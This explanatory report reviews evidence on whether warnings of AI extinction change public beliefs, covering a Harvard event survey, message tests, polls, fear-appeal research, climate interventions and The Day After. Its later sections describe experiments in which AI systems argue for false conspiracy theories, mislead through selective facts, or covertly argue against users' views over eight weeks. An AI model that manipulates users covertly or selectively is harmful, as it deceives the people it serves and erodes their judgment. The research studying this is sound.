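*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for another 35 before the audience asked questions.

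Participants chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median rose by 20 points when a few people near the middle crossed the boundary between ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

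People who had heard little about the subject changed most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people lacked information. It also fits the earlier evidence that well-informed people, such as the sceptics who spent eight weeks on the Forecasting Research Institute's project, rarely change their views. The apparent fall among self-described experts means very little, because only two of them changed their answer. Participants also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Those who found the talk eye-opening might have decided they had known less than they thought, which would create some of the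 same pattern.

Newcomers, who have no settled view, may also be more likely to go along with a confident speaker or a sympathetic audience, whether or not the argument is good. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had heard little before. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could also raise both.

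The study had no control group, and the speaker at the event co-wrote the paper. Another 40 people answered the first survey but couldn't be matched to a second one. Some may have left because they were unimpressed. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4 points instead of 6. The audience was also unusually worried from the start, since 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

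### Jobs, children or extinction?

The main evidence for avoiding the subject of extinction is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

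Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth out of six.

This is useful evidence about which messages people prefer, but the method can't show whether a message puts anyone off. Scores in a MaxDiff test are relative, so one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without reading a message, 10% after reading one about extinction, and 12% after reading one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it doubled the number of signatures.

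People may also be wrong about what would move them to act, and the October test did not check this by giving them a petition to sign. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared how persuasive people expected messages to be with how persuasive they turned out to be. The message with the higher rating was more persuasive only about 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One message about mental health, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people chose the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. Better wording might likewise improve the score for extinction, but the extinction theme was unpopular in enough groups that wording is unlikely to be the only problem.

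Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by terror management, but their test didn't measure thoughts of death or compare deadly threats with similar threats that kill nobody. The test's other results don't fit that explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, but they did better than the messages about extinction. In focus groups, participants who were worried about children kept mentioning two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. If thoughts of death made people reject a message, messages about weapons and children should have done badly too.

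The paper also gives a simpler explanation, that people respond to threats that seem close and concrete. This would explain why messages about jobs and children succeeded, and would fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that applying terror management to AI is "inferential" and that direct experimental evidence is lacking, but its advice to campaigners is much less cautious.

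The four researchers work in campaigning, communications and policy. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which had already surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The researchers had some stake in confirming Seismic's earlier recommendation, but no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to fail, since they say such warnings moved them to act.

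They hope that anger about lost jobs or harmful chatbots will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their strategy depends on this, but the test didn't examine it. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. If so, a campaign that never mentions extinction could win broad support without reducing the risk of extinction.

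### What happened after the September warnings?

The public warnings by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in September 2026 reached far more people than any experiment. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked the same question before and after the warnings.

The share of Americans polled who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about the same size, the true change could have been anywhere from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life showed a slight fall between March and September.

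In the September poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight. If the warnings had moved all of these people by a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as the headlines moved Hoes and Gilardi's readers, the share with a negative view would have risen to about 43%. The actual rise was less than half as large. Many people had probably heard similar warnings before, and a news story heard in passing has less effect than one people are paid to read. The question was also about society in general, so some people could have become more worried about extinction without changing their answer.

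YouGov reported in 2025 that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans in several surveys to name three possible causes of human extinction. Otto Barten reports that 7% mentioned AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, which had 300 participants. Barten calls the method rough, and some participants plainly didn't take the questions seriously. Still, awareness more than tripled during years of warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people shut the warnings out. The warnings can't explain the whole increase, because AI also became far more capable and familiar over the same period.

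A poll that happened to be under way on 8 September would provide a better test. Researchers could compare people interviewed just before the news broke with those interviewed just after. Both groups would have answered the same questions within a few days of each other, so other events would have had little time to change their views.

### People who would rather not read the warning

Everyone in the experiments was paid to read the material, and the Harvard audience chose to come. The evidence therefore leaves out people like those Joep Meindertsma kept meeting, who would rather not look into the danger. A warning could persuade nearly everyone who reads it and still fail because most people avoid reading it.

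In Hou and colleagues' study, only 3 of the 100 people who read the Doomsday packet were excluded for failing the comprehension test, compared with 82 of the 800 who read the other packets. This is weak evidence that the subject didn't make people pay less attention, since more of them should have failed if it had. But the articles and test questions were different, so the Doomsday packet may just have been easier or more interesting.

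Researchers could measure avoidance directly by letting participants choose what to read. Half would see a list of articles that included one headed "AI could kill everyone", and the other half would see the same list with "AI could take control from everyone" instead. If people avoid thoughts of death, fewer should choose the article about AI killing everyone. Everyone could then read the article they had been offered, which would show whether those who avoided it were also harder to persuade.

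### From belief to action

The studies provide much more evidence about belief than about behaviour.

| Study | Comparison | Belief | Worry or general attitude | Support for policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Random groups, one with no headlines | AI's capability of catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 points out of 5 | No result in the article | No result in the article | No result in the article |
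| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | Same people before and after | Less faith in safety testing; loss of control inconclusive | More negative about AI's effect on society | Not measured | Not measured |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | Same people before and after | Chance of extinction up 4 to 11 points | Up 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 10 | Asked about a pause in AI development | Not measured |
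| Kestin and Soares | Same people before and after | Average probability up 6 points | Not measured | Strong agreement on global priority up from 73% to 85% | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages against each other | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Extinction last for expected action |
| Reuters | Different samples, August and September | Not measured | Negative view of AI up from 36% to 39% | 55% favoured slowing down; no earlier figure | Not measured |

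Support for policies to slow or restrict AI is high, but it is hard to attribute that support to warnings of extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Barten says that people who name AI as a possible cause of extinction often favour strong measures such as a government-imposed pause, but so do some people who don't name it. People who dislike AI for other reasons may be more willing both to call it deadly and to support restricting it.

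Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring action. In at least one of their experiments, they asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, but their short article reports only the results for beliefs. If 10% of people sign a petition without reading a warning and 13% sign after reading a warning about extinction, a new study would need about 1,770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also include a group that reads about AI's effect on jobs, because campaigners need to know which message works better as well as whether extinction warnings work at all.

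Nobody has measured how long the effects last. In every experiment, participants answered questions in the same session as the reading, and the Harvard audience answered on the same evening. The Existential Risk Observatory has suggested that about half of such changes persist, but that figure comes from research on newspaper opinion pieces, not from its own tests. The effects of extinction warnings could fade faster, since little in daily life reminds most people of the danger, or last longer, now that AI is so often in the news. Prolific lets researchers contact the same participants again, so a follow-up a month later would be cheap. It would also test terror management theory more fairly, because some of the defences the theory describes appear only after people have stopped thinking about death.

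## What do studies of other threats suggest about changing minds?

Researchers have run only a few experiments on warnings of extinction from AI, but they have studied frightening messages about other dangers since the 1950s. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on tooth decay. A net 36% of students moved towards the recommended habits after the mildest lecture, compared with only 8% after the most frightening one, which included pictures of diseased mouths. The result suggested that too much fear makes people ignore a warning, which is also what critics of extinction messages expect. Most later studies have suggested the opposite.

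### How fear appeals are supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) is the best-known theory of how people respond to fear appeals. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, explain that people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message.

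If the threat seems real, people become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who think both are true try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. The others try to control their fear instead. They may deny the danger, stop thinking about it, or dismiss the message as manipulation.

A man who reads that AI could kill everyone and finds the idea absurd will ignore it. If he finds it plausible but can't think of anything that would help, the model predicts that he will tell himself it won't happen or avoid the subject. The people who told Joep Meindertsma they would rather not look into it fit this prediction, which doesn't depend on any special fear of death.

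### Does strong fear backfire?

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the results of more than 100 articles, mainly on health risks such as smoking and HIV. On average, stronger fear appeals changed attitudes (*r* = .14), intentions (.11) and behaviour (.15) slightly more than weaker ones did. They also produced more denial and avoidance (*r* = .20), and people who reacted defensively were less likely to accept the advice.

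The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples with about 27,000 participants. It found much the same average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (*d* = 0.29), and found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Individual studies have occasionally found that attempts to change minds backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. One such result among hundreds of studies could easily be due to chance.

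Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested terror management theory. In 89 of their 248 samples, people received messages that explicitly mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death makes a message more effective when the recommended behaviour raises self-esteem and less effective when it lowers self-esteem, and that mentioning death has more effect after a delay. The data supported none of these predictions. This is further evidence against the idea that warnings about AI fail because they mention death, although the messages were about a person's own death rather than everyone's.

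### Fear without a remedy

Researchers disagree more about what happens when a message frightens people without offering a solution. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argued that most studies in earlier reviews couldn't answer this question. They included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

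Witte and Allen, by contrast, found that threat and efficacy each helped, with no significant interaction between them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without a statement about efficacy worked less well but did no harm. The disagreement may come partly from what the studies measured. The six studies are a small sample, but they recorded actions, while much of the larger literature relies on what people say they think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

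Fear without a remedy may therefore change people's opinions but not their behaviour. That would fit the polls on AI, in which many people say they are concerned but few do anything about it.

Efficacy is also where AI differs most from the threats in these studies. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of lung cancer whatever other smokers do. A letter she writes to a politician about AI has almost no effect on the chance of extinction unless many other people write too. The findings on fear appeals would apply to AI only if people saw acting together as a remedy.

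Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals worked better when they explained that the recommended action was effective, but assuring people that they could carry it out made no difference. If the same is true of AI, a warning needs to give readers good reasons to think that a particular measure, such as mandatory safety tests, would reduce the risk, but it doesn't have to convince them that they can stop a laboratory by themselves.

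Experts disagree, however, about whether the danger from AI is real and which measures would work. Nearly everyone accepts that smoking kills, so a smoker who reads a warning can quickly turn to what to do about it. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is close to impossible doesn't reach that question, so a better remedy won't help to persuade them. An experiment could separate disbelief from helplessness by giving each participant an extinction warning, a case for a specific policy, both, or neither. If helplessness causes dismissal, the warning should change more people's behaviour when it comes with the case for the policy.

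### What 63 countries' worth of climate messages did

Climate change is a closer parallel than smoking, because one person can do very little about it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions proposed by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants received one intervention, chosen at random, or read a passage from a literary text. The study then measured four outcomes. The last was how much of a dull task participants would do to plant trees. They could search through numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

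| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information | "Doom and gloom" messages | +12.1 percentage points |
| Pages completed to plant trees (0–8) | None | No increase |

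Most of the effects were small. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for an increase, and people who were unsure changed their beliefs more than firm believers or firm sceptics. A message meant to make climate change feel closer raised belief even among sceptics. Such messages may therefore still work despite the weak evidence for construal level theory, though this one may have worked by giving people information rather than by making climate change feel closer.

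The gloomy messages made people more willing to share climate information, including people who mostly doubted climate change. But they reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, and they reduced tree planting. A campaigner who measured only sharing would have thought the messages worked. Jacob Coxon's post about AI spread widely, but that doesn't show that it persuaded any doubters.

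The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 interventions increased planting. This was an exploratory analysis, and nobody knows whether the same interventions would produce more donations or votes. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), which reports a similar tournament, found that telling people their carbon footprint didn't change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote the method.

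Far fewer people are convinced of the risk of extinction from AI than of the risk from climate change, so a campaign about AI would have more room to change beliefs. But climate campaigners can honestly say that scientists agree and that the damage has begun. To make extinction from AI feel close, a campaigner would have to name a date that experts dispute or use present incidents that are far less severe than extinction. Asking people to think about their children's future avoids this problem, but it would help only if they thought AI might threaten that future.

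### The lesson of *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City. People who hope a film could change minds about AI often mention President Ronald Reagan, who saw it before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

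Studies of the public found smaller effects. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in opinions about nuclear policy. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found some changes in viewers' attitudes, but not the dramatic shift many people had expected. Surveys like these could have missed part of the effect, because newspapers and campaigners had been discussing the film for weeks before it was shown, and some people may already have changed their minds.

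The story about Reagan is also weaker evidence than it first appears. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in the same diary entry he concluded that the country needed a deterrent. The treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader only in 1985. The film may have strengthened Reagan's resolve, but nobody can tell from his diary how much it affected the treaty.

Neither reading transfers easily to AI. Viewers in 1983 already knew about nuclear weapons and what two of them had done to Japan, so the film could only make a familiar danger more vivid. Most viewers of a film about AI would know much less about the subject and might learn more from it. But they would also have to believe that the events could happen, and many might dismiss the film as science fiction. The Reagan story would be a useful model only if a film reached someone who had the power to act and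 was already inclined to do so.

### Changing minds by conversation

Unlike a film viewer, a person in a conversation can raise their own objections. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI system made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed. The effects were unusually large (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15), and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs serve emotional or social needs and that evidence would do little to change them.

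*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) then tested what made the conversation work by changing one part at a time. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The standard conversation reduced confidence by an average of 10.9 points. The reduction was 11.6 points when the researchers told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, and only 3.8 when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

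In their second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. So people seem to have responded mainly to relevant evidence, and less to rapport or feeling heard. But most people didn't abandon their theory. In the first experiment, only 16.5% of those who initially thought it more likely true than false ended up thinking the opposite.

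If people dismiss AI risk for reasons that are factually wrong, a similar conversation could help. Someone who believes that a chatbot can only repeat sentences from its training data could learn otherwise in a few minutes. But nobody can yet refute a forecast that AI progress will slow down. The AI systems in these experiments could also draw on decades of investigations when they discussed the moon landing or the September 11 attacks. On extinction from AI, they would have to rely on disputed arguments, and people might reasonably wonder whether an AI company's product is a neutral source.

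### AI can argue for either side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method could also spread false beliefs. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI system to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false, yet people rated the arguments in favour as slightly stronger than the arguments against.

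Accuracy did have some advantages. Arguments against the theories moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the AI to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief from arguments in favour to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0.

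Even so, people who heard mostly accurate claims could come to believe something false. An AI system can mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A writer on AI risk could do the same without saying anything false, by listing only real incidents and alarming resignations, or only failed predictions of disaster.

An argument's success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence that its conclusion is correct. Suppose a skilled speaker can persuade 40% of an audience of a claim if it is true and 38% if it is false. Each listener is then only about 1.05 times as likely to be persuaded if the claim is true, so each change of mind is weak evidence for it. For the same reason, the audience's higher estimates after the Harvard event add very little to the case that AI will kill everyone.

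### One conversation or eight weeks of hints

Participants in these experiments are paid to discuss a subject they might never discuss otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared that kind of conversation with persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 American voters to use it, and chose universal basic income as the subject because few people have firm opinions about it. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view over eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

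The single conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the conversation shifted opinion by 21 percentage points. The covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

This is partly because 40% of the covert group never came across the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic subjects. But even among people who did receive covert arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot also wrote less about basic income in covert conversations (a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one). And the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it had time to fade. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about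 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

Most people hear about extinction from AI much as the covert group heard about basic income, briefly and while doing something else. A proper conversation might move them much further if their views on extinction are as unsettled as those on basic income. Poll answers change with the wording, which suggests they are. If so, someone persuasive arguing the opposite might move them back just as easily. Conversations, like written warnings, also fail to reach people who avoid the subject.

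### Better judgment or a chosen conclusion?

In all these studies, success means moving people towards a conclusion chosen in advance. That is reasonable for smoking or climate change, where the evidence is overwhelming. It makes much less sense for extinction from AI, where informed people's estimates range from well below 1% to above 50%. A campaign that moved everybody to 50% and another that moved everybody to 0.1% could both succeed by this measure, though at least one would leave people with a badly wrong estimate.

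Presenting facts without trying to persuade doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Just the Facts*, the AI that was supposed only to inform people still gave them counterarguments to their theory, and it was not asked to make the best case for it. On a question that experts dispute, a fair conversation should present the strongest evidence on both sides and explain where the disagreement lies. It would succeed if people understood the arguments better, even if their estimates of the risk stayed the same.

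To test whether a course on AI risk improves people's judgment or just makes them more worried, researchers could show people who have taken it both sound and flawed studies about AI, with reassuring and worrying examples of each. If their judgment has improved, they should give more weight to the sound studies than to the flawed ones, whether the results are reassuring or worrying. If they have only become more worried, they will give more weight to the worrying studies, including the flawed ones.

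Teaching people to distrust persuasion isn't enough either. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 participants that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the average change in political attitudes by about half. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, perhaps because the evidence about conspiracy theories is much stronger than the evidence about most political questions. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing whether their warning also makes people less responsive to accurate information. If it reduces the effect of good and bad arguments equally, it makes people harder to persuade without improving their judgment.
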